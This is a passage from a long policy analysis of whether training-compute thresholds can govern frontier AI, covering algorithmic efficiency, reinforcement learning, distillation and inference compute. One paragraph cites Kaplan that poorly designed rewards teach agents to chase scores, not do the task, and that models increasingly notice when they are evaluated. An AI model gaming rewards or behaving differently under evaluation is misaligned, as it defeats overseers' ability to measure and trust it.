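California may adopt something similar. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, published a non-binding report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reported. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the disclosures would be quarterly and that the state could cap the share of compute used by AI systems doing AI research.

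This measures something that training compute leaves out almost entirely. A thousand agents running experiments may add nothing to any model's official total, yet they could find the method that makes the next model much stronger. But using AI for AI research is very hard to define. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug in the training code is doing it in some sense, and so is a safety team whose agents test a new model. Wiblin, who supports the plan, warns that companies could relabel their work unless legislators draft the definition carefully. He also notes that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra mentioned several of the report's proposals when he welcomed it, but not the cap.

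Legislators would also have to decide which companies must report. If they reuse SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, a company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would not have to disclose how it divides its compute, even if most of its research was automated.

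## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Better methods can make up for less training compute, so the case for compute thresholds depends on how quickly methods improve. Everyone in the debate agrees that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Heim and Koessler describe the fall as gradual and shared by the whole field, while Hooker and Ball point to small models that overtook large ones within a year or two. Current estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. A threshold would stay meaningful for a couple of years at the slowest of these rates, but could be out of date before a legislature can amend it at the fastest.

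### How researchers measure it

Algorithmic efficiency is a ratio. A researcher picks a level of performance and compares what two sets of methods need to reach it:

efficiency gain = compute needed with the old methods / compute needed with the new methods

It is hard to measure how much compute last year's methods would need to match a new frontier model, because nobody trains a frontier model a second time with old methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could estimate it. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. It then extends the scaling curve for its 2025 methods until the curve reaches the 2026 model's performance. If that happens at 10^26 FLOP, the new methods are a little over 3 times as efficient. Davidson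 has heard rumors of efficiency gains of 10 times a year and guesses that companies calculate them this way.

Outsiders don't have these curves, so they fit trends to published results. The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Ho and colleagues gathered over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two common test texts, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and training token counts for more the later the model appeared. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement over those years than better algorithms did.

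Estimates since then range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. The top figure comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is how fast later developers cut the compute needed to reach a level of benchmark performance that someone else has already reached.

### Why the estimates differ so much

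Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which mostly reflects pretraining. Benchmark scores also rise with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training data that resembles the test questions. Suppose a developer's pretraining becomes 3 times as efficient, and improvements to its post-training raise benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. Text prediction would show a gain of about 3 times, and benchmark scores would show about 15 times. Both figures are correct, but the larger one includes gains that a scaling law for pretraining doesn't cover.

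The choice of starting point matters even more. The first model to reach a given level of capability rarely uses compute efficiently, because its developer was focused on reaching that level. Later developers know that it can be done and roughly how.

DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and became the base model for DeepSeek-R1, is the most famous example. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its layers contain many small networks and the model sends each token to only a few of them. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so its pretraining took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

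DeepSeek's technical report says the company pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The model scored 88.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, scored 88.6% but used about 11.5 times as much pretraining compute.

The factor of 11.5 in five months mostly reflects how far Llama was from the best methods of mid-2024, because Meta had chosen a plain dense design that was easier to train reliably. As a rate of progress, it would be more than 300 times a year, and hardly anyone believes that methods improve so fast. GPT-4 is a fairer starting point, since it was the strongest model of its day. Outsiders estimate that its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 6 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's, and it came out 21 months earlier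 with a slightly lower MMLU score. On this comparison, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, the same as the historical trend. This probably understates the gain, because DeepSeek-V3 was better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming by more than the MMLU scores suggest.

The catch-up rate is mostly the wrong one for a frontier developer that wants to stay below a threshold, because that developer has to reach a new level of capability with limited compute and has nobody ahead of it to learn from. A regulator who worries about how many companies will be able to build today's most dangerous model next year should use the catch-up rate, which is the more alarming of the two.

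### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates treat a better method as if it multiplied everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on that. The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing the main innovations of those years from small models and measuring how much each contributed. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. Going by the literature, the rest explained less than another factor of 10, so the total was under 100.

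Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. Before the transformer, language models typically used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In tiny models the transformer was only modestly better, but its advantage grew with compute because its loss fell faster. Extrapolating to the size of recent models, they could account for a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The gain in small models was under 100 times over 11 years, or at most 1.5 times a year, so someone who had kept training small models would have seen much slower progress than the headline figure.

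If the best methods help mainly in large runs, a developer who shrinks a run loses some of their benefit as well as the compute, which strengthens the case for compute thresholds. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

How much new methods help a smaller training run depends on the gap in compute between it and the larger one. Davidson suggests a second calculation for the company in the earlier example. The company trains a model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 budget, and asks how much compute its 2025 methods would have needed to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5 instead of a little over 3. Davidson wants to know whether AI could improve itself explosively without more chips, but this is also the right figure for a developer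 whose runs can't grow because of a threshold. Davidson expects the two figures to be close when companies measure their progress every few months, since compute grows little in between. By the same reasoning, a developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP when it could have used 3 × 10^26 loses little of its methods' advantage, while someone with only 10^21 may lose most of it.

Small models have sometimes improved quickly too. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a very small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. The record time has fallen from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes, a factor of more than 15. Even averaged over the whole period to December 2026, that is about 3 times a year. Contestants tune everything for this one task, and part of the gain comes from keeping the chips busier rather than using fewer operations. Still, the speedup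 is hard to reconcile with the idea that only large developers benefit from better methods.

### What this does to a fixed threshold

Suppose some capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how soon the compute needed would fall below each threshold at three constant rates of decline.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Capability reaches 10^25 after | Reaches 10^24 after | Compute needed after three years |
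|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 10^23 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 to 14 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The bottom right entry is a reason not to extend the highest estimate very far. A single A100, a chip from 2020, could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in under three weeks. It is very hard to believe that this will be enough to train a model as capable as today's largest by the end of 2029. A rate measured on a handful of recent models can also easily include one-time gains.

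But even at the rate in the middle row, a legislature would have trouble keeping a threshold up to date. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions once a year and can only recommend changes. If a recommendation takes a year to become law, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of the review will need 10^25 by the time the new threshold applies. The European Commission can change its threshold without passing a new act, so it has a better chance of keeping up.

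Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency gains are gradual, which is reasonable if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. A company would then wait about two years for a tenfold saving, while its rivals used the same methods in larger training runs. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, the wait is about one product generation, and a company could plan its next model around the saving.

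Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development if they ever need to. The international agreement Barnett analyzes would ban training above a compute threshold rather than only impose duties on it. Efficiency gains weaken such an agreement because governments must keep lowering the threshold, and dangerous models can eventually be trained on clusters too small to monitor. Compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A card that sustains 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. The compute needed would fall from 10^26 operations to that level in 9 to 10 years if it shrank by a factor of 3 each year, and in four and a half years if it shrank by a factor of 10. These estimates don't account for whether the model would fit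 in the card's memory.

Barnett, who favors much stricter thresholds than any now in force, concedes that governments would also have to restrict research into more efficient training if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government can always lower a threshold or buy back chips, but it can't make people forget a method they already know.

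### Developers short of chips

Export controls provide a rough test of how far better methods can replace compute, because Chinese developers have had fewer advanced chips than American ones for several years. By late 2026 they had matched much of what American developers could do, but with a delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefit of following American companies.

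The article compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, adopt proven efficiency gains, buy the same reinforcement learning tasks for less, read about promising techniques or steal secrets. Smuggled chips and access to American ones also help, so followers' progress is not a clean test of how much compute a given capability needs.

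If all developers use the same methods and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a company 6.5 months behind the leader can match the leader's older model with a bit more than half the compute the leader used. If it falls by a factor of 10, the company needs between a quarter and a third as much, and at a factor of 60, about a ninth. So we would expect developers with several times less compute and access to most of the same ideas to be about half a year behind, even if their methods are no better than anyone else's.

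Developers short of chips have not overtaken the leaders or matched their capabilities at the same time. This supports the view that compute matters at the frontier, but it gives much less support to any particular compute threshold. A model half a year behind the frontier in late 2026 is far stronger than anything that existed when legislators first chose 10^26 operations as a threshold, and DeepSeek showed that a follower can build a very good model with a thirtieth of that compute.

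ChinaTalk also uses the scaling laws to argue that the United States could slow down and keep its lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so an American company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than people expect. By the same reasoning, a leading company would lose less by shrinking its training runs than the circumvention argument suggests.

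### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published two reports in November 2026 that are relevant to whether progress has sped up and whether compute was the reason.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyze OpenAI's loss figures for the 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. They fit two straight lines with a break between them, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

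The scaling exponents give a rough idea of what those numbers mean in compute. OpenAI's loss was still around 0.9 before the acceleration. Under the re-fitted formula, a company that kept its methods fixed would need between 5 and 60 times as much compute to lower a loss of 0.9 by 0.156, depending on whether the unavoidable loss is 0.3 or 0.6. For a fall of 0.022, it would need only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much. (The exponents come from other models and other text, so these are orders of magnitude at best.)

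The figure for the slow period is surprisingly low, because better algorithms alone should have given about a threefold gain each year, and OpenAI was also getting many more chips. The company evidently used most of its gains for something other than lowering the loss, such as making its models smaller and cheaper to run. Part of the later acceleration would then come from OpenAI returning to larger training runs rather than from a sudden jump in how fast methods improve.

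A forum user, gw (2026), makes this case in more detail in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart, and large training runs usually take three or four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the chips it had accumulated in a few successively larger runs. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits OpenAI's own account, which credits long-term investment in research and compute more than automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts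 this but doesn't rule it out.

METR had much better access for its other report. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including training compute and historical figures for algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the speed-up was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

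METR ruled out only faster growth in compute as the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's compute was growing all along, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and that growth presumably still accounted for part of each year's progress. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. New data, extra staff or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but could not explain why it lasted.

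Doubling the pace of progress can shorten the useful life of a threshold by much more than half. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, the long-run average for the field, that the efficiency of methods used to triple each year, and that the index rises by the same amount whenever the product of compute and efficiency grows by the same factor. That product then used to grow 12-fold a year. If the index now rises 1.9 times as fast, the product must grow by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, each year. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency must now grow 28-fold a year, or 10-fold at the low end of METR's interval. Efficiency here includes every improvement to the finished model, such as better post-training. The growth rates are assumptions, because Anthropic's real ones are not public.

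Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. That reason is evidence against one of Heim and Koessler's premises, that efficiency gains spread evenly across the field, because if they did, Anthropic would have had little to redact.

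### Whether better algorithms take compute to find

Defenders of compute-based rules can also reply that better methods may reduce the compute in a training run, but if finding those methods takes vast numbers of chips, only companies with that many chips will find them.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests this, since experiments and other research used far more of its compute than final training runs did. The work on scale suggests it too, because someone who trains only small models can't see the advantage of a method that helps only large ones. In Davidson's example, mixture of experts looks like a 10% saving at 10^20 FLOP, so a small laboratory might well decide it isn't worth the trouble.

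The best direct study, however, concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In that study, the 2025 paper that found rising compute requirements for the more resource-intensive innovations, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100s. But the list includes only ideas that worked and leaves out the failed experiments around them, which account for a large part of a research budget.

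Muon, a procedure for updating a model's parameters, is evidence both that small experiments can produce better algorithms and that making those algorithms reliable at scale can take much larger ones. It was developed in 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, where an experiment takes minutes. The Chinese developer Moonshot later reported that Muon roughly halved the compute needed to train a language model. Moonshot first had to change how Muon scales its updates and add a correction that keeps parameters from growing too large, and it learned that these changes were necessary by training bigger models.

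Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also seems to think that ideas are scarcer than chips. He writes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI researchers could produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If simple ideas went unnoticed for years, a shortage of experiments probably wasn't the reason.

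The researchers who do this work value compute highly but would trade some of it for coding agents. For *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October 2026, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. When a team gives up experiments for agents, much of the compute it saves therefore goes to running the agents.

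METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back progress in the next 12 months. It is not very sure of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic also spends billions of dollars a quarter on chips for research and internal use, so we can't infer from this finding how well a company with a hundredth of the budget would do.

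Small experiments seem to produce a good share of the ideas, and large ones are needed to find out which ideas work in a frontier model. Having a lot of compute is therefore an advantage in the search for better methods, but researchers can contribute without it.

The big companies' research advantage may not help thresholds on individual models work, and may even weaken them. The experiments used to develop a method may not count toward the official compute total of the model that uses it, and a company with private methods can match its rivals while staying below a threshold. The more compute this research takes, the more likely it is that such a company is one the laws were written to cover. Its lead would be temporary, since employees change jobs and, as ChinaTalk notes, ideas spread through San Francisco house parties. But when the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold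 each year, a lead of a few months is long enough to train and release a model.

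## Whether other compute can replace training compute

Developers can also improve a model by using compute outside pretraining. They can use it for reinforcement learning, have a stronger model teach a weaker one, or let the finished model work longer on each question. If these substitutes are good enough, a company can keep a model's official compute total low and still be at the frontier. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that these methods shift compute use without eliminating it. Reinforcement learning counts as training, a stronger model has to exist before it can teach, and a model that works longer on each question uses more compute every time it answers.

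Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind described the problem in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025). When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute and predicted capability fairly well. It has since become a worse guide, for these reasons:

1. An operation used for one kind of training can add far more capability than an operation used for another.
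2. Developers use a lot of compute on methods that fall outside the usual sum of pretraining and post-training.
3. What a model can do in practice also depends on its tools and on how much compute it uses to answer.

Regulators could account for better pretraining methods by lowering the training compute threshold from time to time. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough for the newer methods, because nobody knows how much capability each one adds or how they interact.

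### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

To train a reasoning model, a developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises or bugs in software that comes with tests. The model generates many attempts at each problem, and the training program reinforces the steps in the successful ones. The developer doesn't have to supply worked solutions. xAI trained Grok 4.5 this way on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and single attempts could run for many hours, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

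Each token in an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter to write and 6 to learn from. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long:

8 × (100 × 10^9) × (6.4 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24, so the extra stage adds less than 6%.

An addition of this size can greatly change a model. Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1, which it believes OpenAI built from an earlier model, GPT-4o, with extra training worth less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Continued pretraining with the same compute would have achieved almost nothing, because under the re-fitted scaling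 law, 10% more compute lowers the reducible loss by less than 2%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from about 10% to 71% on a high-school mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

These examples are favorable because they come from mathematics and science, where a program can easily check the answer. It isn't certain that o1 came from GPT-4o. Part of o1's gain also comes from inference compute, since it reasons for much longer before answering.

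European and Californian rules both count reinforcement learning, so a developer can't use it to cross a threshold unnoticed. But the rules count every operation equally, and on the o1 figures a model can improve greatly while its official total rises by less than a tenth. Epoch AI also points to reward models, which score answers that no simple program can check. Training one may require generating millions of responses, and Epoch AI says compute rules don't count this work at all. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

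### Equal loss, unequal capability

The most direct evidence on what reinforcement learning adds comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. OpenAI had proposed that companies pace AI development by agreeing on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and compared several models' losses with their scores on a capability index.

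Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. This is useful because few models have taken the same tests, and a test that was hard in 2023 may tell us nothing about a model from 2026. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

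Here, s measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program fits all the abilities and difficulties together so that the predicted scores match the known ones as closely as possible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference entry on the method, explains that a model therefore needs results on only some of the benchmarks.

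As with IQ points, the size of a point depends on the statistical model. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

Kaplan used Anthropic's own version, which covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a companion entry, *Epoch AI*, though the two versions differ by less than 2 points for o1 and o3. The figures in the table appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

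| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the public index's recent pace, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

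This is strong evidence against measuring only pretraining compute. It is weaker evidence against a threshold on total training compute, which would include the reinforcement learning that improved o3. The comparison doesn't include how many operations that reinforcement learning took. The scores also reflect o3's long reasoning during use and ordinary improvements in post-training.

Reinforcement learning depends on what a model has already learned in pretraining, as Pachocki argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, there is no success to reinforce. Epoch AI also thinks that reasoning training needs a strong pretrained model. A developer can therefore replace some pretraining with reinforcement learning, but only once the model is good enough to succeed occasionally.

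Kaplan also sees a safety risk in limiting only pretraining. Developers might turn to small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase scores instead of doing the task. Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behavior was lower for its larger recent models, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that this result is harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated. A compute threshold that ignored post-training would create the same incentive to use small models with heavy reinforcement learning.

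### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI substituted post-training compute for some pretraining compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train. With new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could use these methods to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could instead cost $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

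OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But each practice attempt is slower and more expensive with a larger model, so post-training would have taken longer, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good practice problems. It was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI instead took a smaller model and post-trained it as far as it could before the release in August 2025.

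The savings could not continue for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining after eight months, and four months later the whole run is 5.5 times as large. Reinforcement learning had improved models a lot for the compute it used, mainly because developers had done so little of it. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

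OpenAI's later models did return to better pretraining. Mowshowitz interprets the company's loss figures as showing that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, reached about GPT-4.5's level with GPT-5.5, and was well past it by GPT-6.2. Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining continues to improve. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but the later losses suggest that progress had only paused. These losses are consistent with Epoch AI's forecast but don't confirm it, because better methods also lower the loss.

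Reinforcement learning compute can be counted, which is a good answer to the charge that developers can hide it, but counting it may not bring frontier models over a threshold. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or below about 6 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold could therefore apply to them, but the American one could not. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations also includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

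### Learning from a stronger model

Ordinary training text shows a model only one continuation at a time. If "She poured herself a cup of" is followed by "tea", training raises the probability of "tea". A stronger teacher model provides a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 45% for "tea", 40% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". Distillation in the narrow sense means training a smaller student model to match all of these probabilities, which teaches it much more per token. A developer who can't see the probabilities can still train the student on text the teacher has written, or use the teacher to filter documents and grade the student's answers.

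Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's early language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation has since become standard practice, mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the two smaller ones. To train Kimi K2, Moonshot had models write entire practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

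A full account of the compute behind a student model would cover its own training, generating the teacher's output, and the teacher's training. The European guidelines include the first two but leave out the third, which is usually by far the largest. Microsoft's phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Much of the text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. Even with that added, phi-4's total is only about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, because it excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o.

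It is hard to say how a law should count a teacher model's training compute when students are distilled from it. If each student inherits the full amount, the law would treat every cheap chatbot distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. If regulators divide the teacher's compute among its students, each student's total depends on how many others the developer trains, including ones it hasn't planned yet.

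Defenders can answer that someone still has to do the large training run. The best-known story of this kind is about Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced in 2024 but never released. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model and used it to generate training data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The story was commercially plausible, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model had played a part in training 3.5 Sonnet.

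The defenders' answer mostly holds when a company distills from its own large model, though European law may not cover a teacher model that the company keeps in-house.

The answer fails when the teacher belongs to another company. The large run then counts toward the other company's model, and the student's developer may never train anything large. Buying the teacher's output is not very expensive. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 in mid-2026, so 100 billion tokens would have cost $5 million, compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations. Sellers usually prohibit customers from training competing models on the output. They also rarely reveal the teacher's full probabilities for each token, and the text is less useful for distillation without them. Anyone running an open-weight model can get both the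 text and the probabilities without paying its developer.

Compute thresholds don't prevent distillation. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington wanted "anti-distillation measures" as well as stricter export controls, which suggests that they don't expect control over chips to be enough. A regulator who mainly wants to see new dangers early can worry less, because a student model that only imitates its teacher will rarely surpass it across the board, so a new ability will usually appear in the teacher first. But a threshold does little for a regulator who wants to limit how many companies have a dangerous ability, because later companies can get that ability through distillation without crossing the threshold.

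### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A finished model can use more compute on each question by writing a longer chain of reasoning, which gives it room to split up a hard problem and check its work. It can also make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. Compute grows in proportion to the number of attempts. In practice, extra attempts help less than these figures suggest because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and they don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Someone also has to recognize the right answer, which is easy for a program with tests and much harder for a business plan. Choosing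 the most common answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI notes that o3 does much better when it can use tools, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes Claude much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that no compute threshold takes account of inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get a frontier-level model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using an unusually large amount of inference. Only the last needs no additional training. Ansari illustrates it with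 hypothetical numbers: an ability might take 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it reasons longer or samples repeatedly.

They can still be used to examine the reply that inference has to be paid for at every use. Under the re-fitted scaling law, the best model for 10^26 operations has about 900 billion parameters, and the best one for 10^24 has about a tenth as many. Suppose the smaller model needs 100 times as many tokens to give equally good answers. Each answer then takes 10 times as much compute as the larger model would have used. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training, but uses about 1.6 × 10^13 more for every token the larger model would have processed. The point at which the saving runs out is:

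(9.9 × 10^25) / (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^12 tokens

A public service that would have needed a trillion tokens a day from the larger model reaches this point in about six days. No company would choose the smaller model for that job, so the defenders' reply holds for mass-market products. But a small group that would have needed only 10 million tokens a day from the larger model would not reach this point for more than 1,600 years. The group could run the smaller model on about 20 H100s working at a tenth of their top speed. The reply therefore fails for rare, valuable tasks, including those that worry legislators most, such as hacking, where an attacker needs a working attack only once.

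Inference is also getting cheaper. The Decoder reports that on a set of coding tasks in mid-2026, Fable 5 used an average of 7.2 million tokens and cost $11.80 per task, while Grok 4.5 scored one point less with 1.9 million tokens and cost $2.49. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

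A developer can let a model work on hard problems for a long time, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. The new model may then solve similar problems quickly, so every later user benefits from inference compute that was used only once. European rules count the compute used to generate such data toward training compute, while California's law has no specific rule on this.

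### Compute per model and compute per company

For a single model, replacing training compute with other compute can reduce the total as well as shift when the compute is used. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell from $202 million to $22 million. No rule for counting compute can include the operations this avoids, because they were never performed.

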